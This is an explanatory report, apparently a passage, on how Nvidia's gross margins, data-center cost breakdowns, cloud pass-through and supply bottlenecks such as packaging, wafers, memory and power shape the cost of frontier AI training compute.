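# How accelerator pricing affects the cost and pace of frontier AI scaling

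## What makes up the price of a training FLOP?

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs; others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data, and almost all of the work is multiplying and adding. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOPs. Developers keep raising that total because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, and the cost of training has risen with it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training a model that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at its release grew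 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and the end of 2023.

Nvidia sells most of the chips behind those runs, and most of what it charges is gross profit. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, about double the $57.0 billion of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers.

### Margin, markup and rent

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after the direct cost of making the product. Markup looks at the same gap from the other end, as a multiple of the cost. If m is the gross margin, then

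price = direct cost ÷ (1 − m)

so a margin of 75% means a price of four times the cost (1 ÷ 0.25). The relation is steeper than it looks. At a 50% margin the price is twice the cost, so a seller that went from 75% to 50% would halve its price. Going on from 50% to 25% would take off only another third (arithmetic, with the cost held fixed).

Margin can also change without a change in price, as is happening at the end of 2026. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in its next quarter because it is absorbing higher component costs on orders whose prices it had already agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). On a product with a fixed price of $100, the direct cost rises from about $25 to $28 or $29, and the markup falls from nearly four times the cost to about three and a half times (own calculation).

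The 74.8% figure is a company-wide average that includes network equipment and gaming cards, so the markup on a particular accelerator may be higher or lower. The figure also changes over time. Nvidia (2026) reported 71.1% for fiscal 2026, which ended in January, and 75.0% for the last quarter of that year. Early in the year, the company took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government began to require licences for selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. That charge explains about two percentage points of the gap between the yearly and quarterly figures (calculated here, assuming all of it counted as cost of sales).

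Gross profit has to pay for designing the next chip, writing the software and running the company, so a better market would not return all of it to buyers. Economists use "rent" to mean income above what a supplier needs to keep producing and developing its product. After $9.2 billion of operating expenses, Nvidia had $77.5 billion of operating income in the October quarter, about 67% of sales (arithmetic). Some of that income is a fair return for betting early on AI chips. The accounts don't separate that part from rent, but a margin this large leaves room for a lot of it. Some of the rent may be scarcity rent, which arises because nobody can expand supply quickly. It goes to whichever firm in the chain controls the scarce thing, and that need not be Nvidia.

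### The formula

What a developer wants to know is the cost of a useful operation, which the price of a chip does not settle:

cost per FLOP = hourly cost of a chip ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

The hourly cost is the chip's total cost of ownership, spread over its life. It includes the accelerator, its share of the server and network, the building, electricity and cooling, repairs, staff, and interest on the money used to buy and run the system. Peak operations per second is the speed on the specification sheet. It depends on the number format, because a chip performs more operations per second when each number has fewer digits, so comparisons between chips are misleading if they mix formats. Utilization is the share of the peak that a real run achieves. It is always below 100%, because processors wait for data from memory or from one another, and because something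 is usually broken in a cluster of many thousands of chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a chip costs $2 an hour with everything included, has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilization. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. On 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days. If utilization drops to 30%, the cost rises to $185 million, the same as if the hourly cost had risen to $2.67. So a developer whose engineers achieve higher utilization can pay more per chip-hour than a rival and still pay less per FLOP.

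Nvidia's price affects the price of a training FLOP through the chip's hourly cost. Cottier and colleagues calculate this from what it cost to acquire the chip, with its share of server and network, and how much value it loses during the run. It loses value mainly because newer chips do the same work for less. They estimate this improvement at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with about 72% of its value after twelve months. For short periods they approximate the loss as 32% a year. At that rate, a chip that cost $40,000 with its server and network (another invented figure) loses about $12,900 in a year, or $1.47 an hour. Reducing the $40,000 by a quarter would reduce this hourly cost by a quarter.

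A cut in the price of accelerators lowers only part of the cost of a training FLOP. Electricity cost depends on the chip's power draw, the local rate and the overhead for cooling, and the cost of the building doesn't depend on the chip's price either. Cottier and colleagues found that accelerators made up an average of 44% of hardware and energy cost for the models whose costs they could break down, and that total excludes buildings and financing. A 10% cut in the price of an accelerator therefore lowers the cost of a FLOP by well under 10%, unless server and network prices fall with it.

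Nvidia's engineering decisions also affect the denominator of the fraction. A new chip at twice the price and three times the speed makes a FLOP cheaper if the other costs per chip no more than triple. Nvidia also sells the links between chips and much of the software that runs on them, and both affect utilization. A rising price per chip is therefore little evidence by itself that a FLOP is getting more expensive.

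Buying the hardware for a training run costs far more than the share of its value that the run uses up. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, consumed $40 million of hardware and energy, but the hardware cost about $800 million to acquire. Someone has to pay that larger sum before the run starts. Developing a model also costs more than training it. By their estimate, experiments, failed attempts and later tuning brought total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run, and research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost in the four models they examined.

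### From the foundry to the developer

Nvidia designs its chips but outsources their manufacture. The *Business* section of its fiscal 2026 annual report lists its main suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea produce the wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. The most important kind for AI is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. A packaging technology called CoWoS connects the HBM to the processor. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products.

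Each of these firms charges its own margin, which Nvidia counts as part of its costs. The quarter of the price that goes on making the product therefore includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers as well as silicon and labour. A developer would still pay those profits if Nvidia made none. When a component runs short, its maker can raise its price and collect scarcity rent that Nvidia would otherwise have kept.

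Nvidia's direct customers include server builders, distributors, cloud companies, system integrators and AI model makers, according to its *Segment Information*, a note on its sales. Many of the chips pass through Taiwanese firms on their way elsewhere. Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan. A server builder adds ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and a case to the chips, and adds its own margin to the price.

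Using older prices, Cottier and colleagues found that Nvidia's own eight-GPU servers cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as eight separate GPUs, depending on the generation. Connecting servers into a cluster multiplied the cost by roughly another 1.23. Multiplying that by their average server factor of 1.64 gives about two dollars of cluster for each dollar of GPU. The additional dollar covers both equipment and markup, and some of the markup went to Nvidia because the servers were its own.

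Then the cloud company houses and powers the machines, borrows to pay for them, and rents them out at a price that includes its own margin. Nvidia can earn a second time at this stage. Tom's Hardware reports $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds, younger cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, under which Nvidia sells the hardware and also receives a share of rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum. Nvidia has also given $105 billion of credit support to a data-center campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases.

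With this many sellers between Nvidia and the developer, a price cut by Nvidia may not reach the developer. The share that does is called the pass-through. If a server builder always keeps a gross margin of 10% and a cloud always keeps 40%, a $1 cut in Nvidia's price lowers the developer's price by $1.85 (1 ÷ 0.9 ÷ 0.6), because each seller applies its percentage to a smaller cost. But a cloud that can rent out every chip it owns at the going rate has no reason to hold its margin at 40%. It can leave its price unchanged and keep the savings.

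### Buying, renting and designing

A developer can get its compute by buying chips, by renting them or by designing its own, and large developers mix these.

A developer that buys Nvidia systems pays Nvidia's margin, either directly or as part of a server's price, and avoids the cloud provider's margin. But it needs the money up front and bears the risk that the chips will lose value faster than it planned.

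A developer that rents Nvidia chips also pays Nvidia's margin, because the cloud provider recovers what it paid for the chips through the hourly rate. When Cottier and colleagues priced the same kind of training runs at public cloud rates, the costs were about twice as high on average as their estimates for owned hardware. The estimates for owned hardware leave out the building, staff and interest, which a cloud provider has to charge for, and the big developers mostly own their chips or negotiate private rates below the public ones, so the gap doesn't measure cloud profit.

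A custom accelerator is a chip that a large AI user designs for itself, usually with a partner such as Broadcom. Google's TPU is the longest-running example. Training on it avoids Nvidia's margin entirely, but still pays the foundry, the memory maker and the design partner, and a smaller production volume has to carry the cost of the design work. A developer that rents TPUs from Google escapes Nvidia's margin and pays whatever margin Google sets. (Buying from AMD, which also sells GPUs, is the same sort of exchange.)

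Nvidia's annual report counts all the major cloud companies as customers, but it also lists Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft among the competitors that design AI hardware for their own use. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies, at $60.1 billion in the October quarter, against $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. These totals don't show who ultimately pays Nvidia's margin, because a hyperscaler may train its own models on the chips or rent them to another developer.

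### When money is the limit, and when chips are

A lower price would lead a developer to do more training only if its budget is what limits it. The compute a developer can use is the smaller of what its budget buys at the current cost per FLOP and what the chips it can obtain can perform in the time available.

A lower price gets a developer more compute when its budget is the limit. With $1 billion, it can buy 500 million chip-hours at $2 each or 667 million at $1.50, a third more. When the supply of chips is the limit, the same price cut adds no chip-hours. The savings may go to the developer, if its contract follows Nvidia's price, or to the cloud provider. A single company can still use its savings to outbid a rival for scarce chips, but the rival then gets fewer, and the total doesn't grow until someone builds more capacity.

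Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on the company's results call on 17 November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware. She has also been interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November (Mint, 2026). Nvidia has an incentive to tell investors that demand exceeds supply, and the claim holds only at its current prices, since a high enough price would end any shortage. The claim also describes the market as a whole. Even when the largest buyers cannot get enough chips, a small laboratory may be unable to afford the ones on offer.

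## How much of the cost of compute is Nvidia's margin?

A developer's savings from an Nvidia price cut depend on the share of its compute bill that goes to Nvidia. No developer publishes that share, so the best substitutes are models of the cost of building and running a data center. Analysts usually state these costs per gigawatt, because builders now measure the size of a site by its power. A one-gigawatt site draws enough electricity for about a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

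### What a gigawatt costs

In late 2025 the broker Bernstein put the cost of a data center full of GB200 NVL72 systems, racks that each hold 72 Nvidia GPUs, at $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Each rack accounted for $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it. GPUs made up 39% of the total, which works out to about $32,000 each. Networking made up roughly 13%, CPUs 3%, and storage just over 1%. Mechanical and electrical systems, such as generators and transformers, made up close to a third.

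Epoch AI published a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt in the same month, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Most of the difference from Bernstein's figure seems to come from what each counts as a gigawatt. A data center needs power for cooling and other overhead as well as for its servers, and Epoch puts the total at around 1.3 times what the IT equipment can draw. Epoch's $44 billion is the cost per gigawatt of IT capacity, and its cost per gigawatt of total power is closer to $30 billion.

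Bernstein's gigawatt appears to cover the whole site, including overhead. A newer Bernstein model, of a data center built with Vera Rubin, the generation of systems Nvidia began shipping in 2026, has 3,557 racks of about 220 kilowatts each, according to 許's *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！*, a Chinese-language news report. The racks total about 783 megawatts, which leaves about 217 for overhead. If the older model has the same proportions, its $35 billion becomes about $45 billion per gigawatt of servers (35 ÷ 0.783), almost the same as Epoch's figure.

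Bernstein estimates that the Vera Rubin data center costs $47 billion, including about $32 billion for racks at $9.1 million each and $15 billion for land, buildings, substations and cooling. Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that Young Liu, chairman of the assembler Foxconn (Hon Hai), gave the same total, number of racks and price per rack. Liu was probably repeating Bernstein's estimate, so his figures shouldn't count as independent support.

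A gigawatt of Vera Rubin costs about a third more than a gigawatt of GB200. Bernstein lists 2,520 petaFLOPS per rack for Vera Rubin and 720 for GB200, both in an eight-bit number format (a petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second). A gigawatt powers fewer Vera Rubin racks, so by our calculation peak speed per gigawatt roughly doubles, and the purchase cost per unit of peak speed falls by about 36%.

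A breakdown reportedly from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, attributes $22 billion per gigawatt to "Nvidia GPU content", out of $34 billion for IT equipment. Buildings and infrastructure bring the total to about $50 billion. These figures have circulated second-hand, so they warrant caution, but they are the only published split that answers the question directly.

The remaining totals vary with the purpose they were produced for. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that each gigawatt costs $50 billion, including land, power, the building and all the equipment. He was presenting a product that shortens installation, and the high cost of an idle site was part of his pitch, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reported. The same month, Bloomberg estimated that a site near Abilene, Texas, would cost about $30 billion, including $17.1 billion for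 chips and servers. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) notes that Bloomberg used the upper end of its range and that the figure describes a scenario, not actual spending.

| Model | Systems | Total per gigawatt | IT equipment | Power counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 2025 | GB200 | $35 billion | $20 billion (arithmetic) | Probably the whole site |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Various | $44 billion | $30 billion | Servers only |
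| Epoch AI, 2026 | GB200 | $38 billion | Servers about $21 billion (arithmetic) | Servers only |
| SemiAnalysis, second-hand | Nvidia | About $50 billion | $34 billion | Unclear |
| Bernstein, 2026 | Vera Rubin | $47 billion | $32 billion | Probably the whole site |
| Bloomberg, 2026 | Unclear | $30 billion | $17.1 billion | Unclear |

IT equipment accounts for 57% to 68% of the purchase cost in every row that lists the full cost. The totals vary far more than this share, but the share determines how much Nvidia's margin matters.

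### How much of it goes to Nvidia

Bernstein's 39% for GPUs is a low estimate of Nvidia's share, because Nvidia also sells many other parts of the rack. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report on Google's chips, points out that Nvidia earns its margin on the entire system, including CPUs, switches, network cards, memory, cables and connectors. If all the processors and network equipment in Bernstein's model came from Nvidia, its share would be 55%. The SemiAnalysis breakdown gives a figure in between, 44% ($22 billion out of $50 billion).

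The range is wider for Vera Rubin. Bernstein assigns about $4.0 million of each rack to GPU systems, $3.2 million to high-bandwidth memory and storage together, and $1.2 million to networking. Nvidia buys the memory and sells it as part of its product, but much of the storage comes from other firms, and the published breakdown doesn't separate the two. Nvidia's share of the $47 billion could therefore be from 30%, for the GPU systems alone, to 64%, for all three items (arithmetic).

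Nvidia's own projections are higher still. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an Nvidia post from August 2026, estimates that each generation of equipment at the Ohio campus that will serve OpenAI could bring the company $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue on 4.25 gigawatts, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. It also values OpenAI's possible purchases through 2030 at roughly $600 billion for about 16 gigawatts, or $37.5 billion per gigawatt. Adding $15 billion per gigawatt to that last figure for land and buildings, as in the Vera Rubin model, would put Nvidia's share of the total at 71%. Nvidia has reason to give investors a high estimate of its future sales, and the first of these data centers won't enter service until 2028. But the projections suggest that Nvidia's share may grow as it sells more of the equipment in each rack.

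Bernstein puts Nvidia's gross profit at about 29% of the cost of the GB200 data center, using a gross margin of roughly 70%. GPUs are 39% of the cost, and 70% of that is only 27%, so the 29% may also include profit on Nvidia's CPUs, which raise the share to 42%, or the margin on the GPUs may have been nearer 74%. On the SemiAnalysis breakdown, a 75% margin makes the gross profit $16.5 billion, a third of the cost of the data center.

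### What a lower margin would save

Set the cost of a complete data center at 1, and let s be the share of it that pays for Nvidia's products. If Nvidia's gross margin is m0, making those products costs s × (1 − m0). At a lower margin m1, Nvidia would charge s × (1 − m0) ÷ (1 − m1) for the same equipment. Subtracting this from s gives the buyer's saving:

saving = s × (m0 − m1) ÷ (1 − m1)

A dollar then buys 1 ÷ (1 − saving) times as much compute as before. This assumes that Nvidia's direct costs stay the same, that the buyer receives the whole price cut and spends the savings on additional complete data centers (buildings and power as well as chips), and that money, not chip supply, limits how much the buyer can build.

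Bernstein's GB200 model offers a check. It compares Nvidia's margin of about 70% with the 50% or so that suppliers of custom chips earn. With s at 0.39, the saving is 0.39 × 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 15.6%, and the same budget buys 18.5% more racks. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives a figure of about 19% twice, once as the saving in total capital cost and once as the number of extra racks. Both can't be right, because a 19% saving would buy 23% more racks. At the stated margin of 70%, only the gain in racks fits. (A saving of 19% would need a starting margin of about 74%, which is what the 29% figure implies if it covers GPUs alone.)

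A 75% margin is a better starting point for the present market than 70%. Nvidia reported an adjusted gross margin of 75.0% for each of the two quarters before October. Given the SemiAnalysis breakdown, that margin means the $22 billion of Nvidia products in a $50 billion data center cost Nvidia $5.5 billion to make. At a 50% margin, Nvidia would sell them for $11 billion, and the data center would cost $39 billion, or 22% less. A developer with a fixed budget would then get 1.28 times as much compute.

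At a gross margin of zero, the saving would be 33% and the developer would get 1.49 times as much compute per dollar. Nvidia couldn't sell at that price for long, so a more useful lower limit is the margin at which it would just cover its operating expenses. In the October quarter, its direct costs were about $29.2 billion (25.2% of its $115.8 billion of revenue) and its operating expenses were $9.2 billion. To break even on the same volume of products, it would have needed $38.4 billion of revenue, which implies a gross margin of 24% (9.2 ÷ 38.4). At that margin, the developer would get 1.42 times as much compute per dollar (own calculation, applying the company-wide margin to data-center products).

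Nvidia would only break even at a 24% margin, so it is unlikely to price that low. It would have no profit to return to shareholders or to absorb losses from bad investments, and it has promised its suppliers $390 billion for future supply and capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. But if lower prices led to higher volumes, operating expenses would be spread over more products, and the break-even margin would fall. A 50% margin wouldn't threaten Nvidia's ability to operate. At the October quarter's volume, it would still have left about $20 billion of operating income (58.4 − 29.2 − 9.2).

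Compute per dollar depends more on Nvidia's share of the cost than on the choice between the two lowest margins. This table shows compute per dollar relative to today, calculated from a starting margin of 75% in every column.

| New gross margin | s = 39% (GPUs only) | s = 44% (SemiAnalysis) | s = 71% (Nvidia's projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| 24% | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.91 |
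| 0% | 1.41 | 1.49 | 2.14 |

The middle column gives the best estimate for systems in use today. The faster training compute grows, the fewer months of scaling a 1.28-fold gain equals.

### Counting by the year

Chips make up a larger share of the yearly cost of compute than of the purchase cost, because they lose their value much sooner than buildings do. Economists calculate the yearly cost of an asset by multiplying its price by a capital recovery factor, which is the fraction of the price that the owner has to earn back each year to recover the price over the asset's life and earn a return on the money tied up in it. Epoch AI's cost model uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, so a dollar spent on servers costs almost twice as much per year as a dollar spent on buildings.

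Epoch's model describes a data center with a gigawatt of GB200 systems, owned by a large American cloud company, that costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the whole site. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives up-front spending of $38 billion and annual running costs of $0.9 billion, and puts servers at 60% of the total cost of ownership. Servers therefore cost $5.1 billion a year. Dividing that by 0.24, the annual cost per dollar of purchase price, implies a purchase price of about $21 billion. That is 56% of the up-front spending, slightly less than the servers' 60% share of annual cost.

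Applying the same method to the SemiAnalysis breakdown changes the results only a little. The $34 billion of IT equipment comes to $8.2 billion a year and the remaining $16 billion to $2.1 billion a year. With Epoch's running costs, the annual total is $11.1 billion. Nvidia's products account for $5.3 billion of this, or 47%, compared with 44% of the purchase cost. Compute per dollar would then rise by a factor of 1.31 instead of 1.28 if Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50%, 1.46 instead of 1.42 if it fell to 24%, and 1.54 instead of 1.49 if it fell to zero (own calculation).

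The shift is small because yearly costs include electricity, which the purchase price leaves out. Where electricity is expensive, the two effects nearly cancel. Bernstein assumes a price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and a bill of about $1.3 billion a year. Adding that bill to Bernstein's GB200 model and applying Epoch's recovery factors raises the GPUs' share of the cost from 39% to only 41%.

Bernstein puts hardware depreciation for Vera Rubin at $7.9 billion a year over six years, about six times the electricity bill. But dividing the full $47 billion by six gives $7.8 billion, so Bernstein seems to have depreciated the land and buildings over the same six years as the racks. Depreciation on the racks alone would be about $5.4 billion a year.

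The most important assumption is how long the chips last. Epoch's estimate of the annual cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. All of the change comes from the equipment. Assigning the entire increase to the servers gives them a calculated 74% of the annual cost at a three-year life, but their true share is lower because part of the increase belongs to the network. A developer that needs the newest chips and replaces them quickly therefore pays a larger share of its costs to Nvidia than a cloud company that keeps old chips running for customers with less demanding work.

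### Could falling margins make compute four times cheaper?

A 75% margin means a price of four times the direct cost, so a chip by itself would be four times cheaper if competition pushed the margin to zero. At the break-even margin of 24%, it would be about three times cheaper. One informal forecast of hardware prices up to 2045 includes the full fourfold gain, as a one-time effect of Nvidia's margin gradually declining.

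But training also requires the rest of the data center, which would cost the same as it does now. This limits how much more compute a developer could get for the same money, even if Nvidia's products were free. If those products make up 44% of the developer's cost, it would get 1.79 times as much compute (1 ÷ 0.56). At the 71% share that Nvidia's projection implies, it would get only about 3.4 times as much.

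*Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) argues against a large effect, saying that compute without Nvidia might cost at most 25% less, all else equal. The reply to the fourfold claim also puts Nvidia's margin at 25% of a data center's cost. That figure looks slightly low, since Bernstein's model gives 27% to 29% and the SemiAnalysis breakdown gives 33% at a 75% margin. Removing 25% of the cost gives 1.33 times the compute for the same money, and removing 33% gives 1.49 times, both far below four.

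The fourfold claim is closer to true when the building already exists. A company that replaces the chips in an old data center pays mostly for IT equipment, and Nvidia's products make up 65% of that cost in the SemiAnalysis breakdown. Halving their price would cut the cost of the upgrade by about 32%. But the site's power supply still limits how many racks it can hold, so the company couldn't use the savings to add more compute there.

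These calculations don't cover a broader version of the claim, in which other costs fall too. High-bandwidth memory accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, so Nvidia's direct costs would fall if memory makers' margins also fell. The cost of buildings, networks and power equipment may also come down over twenty years. These savings would have separate causes, so it would be a mistake to attribute them to a fall in Nvidia's margin.

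### From the data center to the model

Nvidia's margin is a smaller share of the cost of a model than of the cost of compute, because developers also spend money on things other than data centers. In older estimates, Cottier and colleagues attributed 29% to 49% of development cost to research staff, and 44% of hardware and energy cost to accelerators. Accelerators were therefore about 22% to 31% of the full cost of development. A fall in Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% would halve the price of accelerators, which would have saved 11% to 16% of that full cost (arithmetic from these estimates, applying the average accelerator share to all four models).

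Compute still takes the largest part of developers' budgets. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) summarises Epoch AI estimates that compute made up between 57% and 70% of total spending in 2025 at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic spent an estimated $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion on compute. These totals cover whole companies and include inference (running finished models for customers), so they aren't directly comparable with the older estimates for single models.

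For a developer that spends 70% of its budget on compute and runs everything on Nvidia systems, the 22% saving on a data center would cut total spending by 15%. If compute were 57% of the budget, the cut would be 13%. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic does much of its work on chips from Google and Amazon, so it would save less.

A developer that rents its chips may gain less from a cut in Nvidia's prices, because the cloud company may not pass on the whole saving. Suppose the cloud company's costs make up 60% of what it charges, and Nvidia's price cut lowers those costs by 22%. If the cloud company keeps the same percentage margin, the developer's price also falls by 22%, and the developer gets 1.28 times as much compute for the same money. If the cloud company keeps the same profit in dollars, the price falls by only 13%, and the developer gets 1.15 times as much. The results in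 the table are therefore close to an upper limit for a developer that rents, unless the cloud company also has to cut its own margin to compete.

Developers spend most of their research compute budgets on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, rather than on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million of about $5 billion), 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

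The two Chinese figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. Denain and Wu took research spending from MiniMax's and Z.ai's IPO filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and, for the main phase of training, 15% to 35% utilization. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo models. Without their training runs, it falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The shares measure spending. The final runs' share of FLOPs is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

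If OpenAI had paid 22% less for its research compute in 2024, it would have saved $1.1 billion, more than twice what it spent on final training runs. It could have made those runs nearly four times as large in total by putting all of the savings into them and keeping every experiment the same size (own calculation, assuming that it ran entirely on Nvidia systems, received the full price cut and could get the chips). A developer has good reasons not to do this, since it needs experiments to find out which large runs are worth paying for. But a developer that already knows what it wants to train can use a modest fall in the price of compute to make its final run much larger.

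## Would lower prices have meant more chips?

Between 2023 and 2026, it was often doubtful whether developers with more money could have bought more chips. Nvidia might have sold more at lower prices, or it might already have been selling every chip its suppliers could make.

### Holding back and running out

Suppose Nvidia is the only seller, each chip costs $10,000 to make, and buyers want a million fewer chips for every $10,000 increase in price. These numbers are invented.

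| Price | Gross margin | Chips buyers want | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 80% | 2 million | $80 billion |
| $40,000 | 75% | 3 million | $90 billion |
| $30,000 | 67% | 4 million | $80 billion |
| $20,000 | 50% | 5 million | $50 billion |
| $10,000 | 0% | 6 million | $0 |

A seller that can make as many chips as it likes will charge $40,000 each and make three million, even if its factories could make six million. To sell a fourth million, it would have to cut the price to $30,000 for everyone. It would gain $20 billion in profit on the extra chips but lose $30 billion on the three million it could have sold at $40,000. Economists call this restricting output. If a competitor or regulator forced the price down to $20,000, buyers would get five million chips, two-thirds more.

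Now suppose that Nvidia's suppliers can deliver parts for only two million chips. At $40,000 per chip, buyers order three million, so a million orders go unfilled. At $20,000, they order five million and still get two million. The buyers who get chips save $40 billion and Nvidia earns $40 billion less, but no extra chips are available for training larger models. A chip would still sell for about $50,000 on the open market, so a buyer that paid $20,000 could resell it at a $30,000 profit. More often the buyer is a cloud company, which makes the profit by renting the chip out at a rate that reflects the shortage.

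A queue helps distinguish these cases. When a seller restricts output, anyone willing to pay the posted price gets a chip, and the seller has spare capacity. When orders are waiting at the posted price, the seller would earn $30,000 by filling one more, without lowering the price for anyone, so it has no short-term reason to refuse. But a queue doesn't fully rule out that Nvidia restricted supply, because factories take years to build and a real shortage can result from a company ordering too little capacity in an earlier year.

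### What was scarce

Accounts of the early boom are mostly retrospective, dating from 2026, but they broadly agree. CoWoS packaging was the first bottleneck, and power and data-center space were also short. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Jensen Huang*, Huang said that the industry had spent two years expanding CoWoS, doubling capacity several times, and that supply was now in fairly good shape. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists the same earlier constraints and argues that by March 2026 the main limit had become the supply of advanced processors and memory.

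Like a shortage of chips, a shortage of power limits how many chips a buyer can run, whatever the price. A buyer with 100 megawatts available will fill it with the best chips it can get, and a price cut won't give it the power to run more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that suppliers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, Nvidia's 2022 GPU, by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those would have been running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. The rest would have been in transit or waiting for a finished building.

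The wafer shortage of 2026 centres on N3, TSMC's three-nanometre process. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and some of AMD's chips all use it, as do many phone processors. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other factories. TSMC couldn't simply install more machines because it had run short of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space they need. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two more years.

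This limits how much competition can help. A TPU made on N3 wafers uses capacity that could have gone to a Rubin GPU, so a cheaper rival chip changes who gets the wafers without adding any, though it could still add compute if it did more work per wafer. In an interview earlier in 2026 (*Dylan Patel*), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that Google asked TSMC for more TPU capacity in late 2025 and learned that it could have perhaps 5% to 10% more in 2026. Google had to fill some of its data centers with Nvidia GPUs because it couldn't get enough of its own chips made.

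Supply wasn't completely fixed, because phone makers also use N3. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 437,000 wafers to AI in 2026 would have been enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. These chips would also have needed packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and memory was the next to run short. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and nearly four times as much in the newest version. By early 2026 ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, and memory makers had little reason to switch production to HBM unless Nvidia and its rivals paid more for it. A lower price for the finished GPU would have done nothing to increase HBM supply.

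These limits last because new capacity takes time to build. Dylan Patel says that a chip factory takes two to three years and a data center less than one, and that Amazon has built some data centers in eight months. In its tracking of large American sites, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between finishing a data center's roof and switching it on. Micron plans to spend more on construction, but Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* reports that most of the increase is meant to speed up cleanroom space for late 2028 and beyond.

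Huang and Dylan Patel disagree about how serious this is. Huang said that no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years once suppliers see the demand, and that energy worried him more than chips. Dylan Patel expects EUV machines to be the limit by 2028 or 2029. These machines print the finest patterns on wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML can build about 70 a year now, and he forecasts that it will be able to build slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. He estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs the output of about three and a half machines, which cost $1.2 billion in total, while the data center costs about $50 billion. If he is right, unwillingness to pay explains almost none of this part of the shortage. On either account, a price cut in 2026 would have come too late to add wafers that year.

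### Old GPUs that cost more to rent

Sellers have an interest in describing their products as scarce, so rental prices are a useful check on their claims. An old GPU should get cheaper to rent as newer ones do the same work for less. Dylan Patel says that without a shortage, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth about $1 an hour in 2026, when Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, was plentiful, and $0.70 in 2027.

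Instead, H100 rents rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to close to $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian-language news report. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions with neoclouds stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price in a sample of 36 listings was $3.53. The gap between these two figures shows why sources shouldn't be mixed, but both are far above $1.

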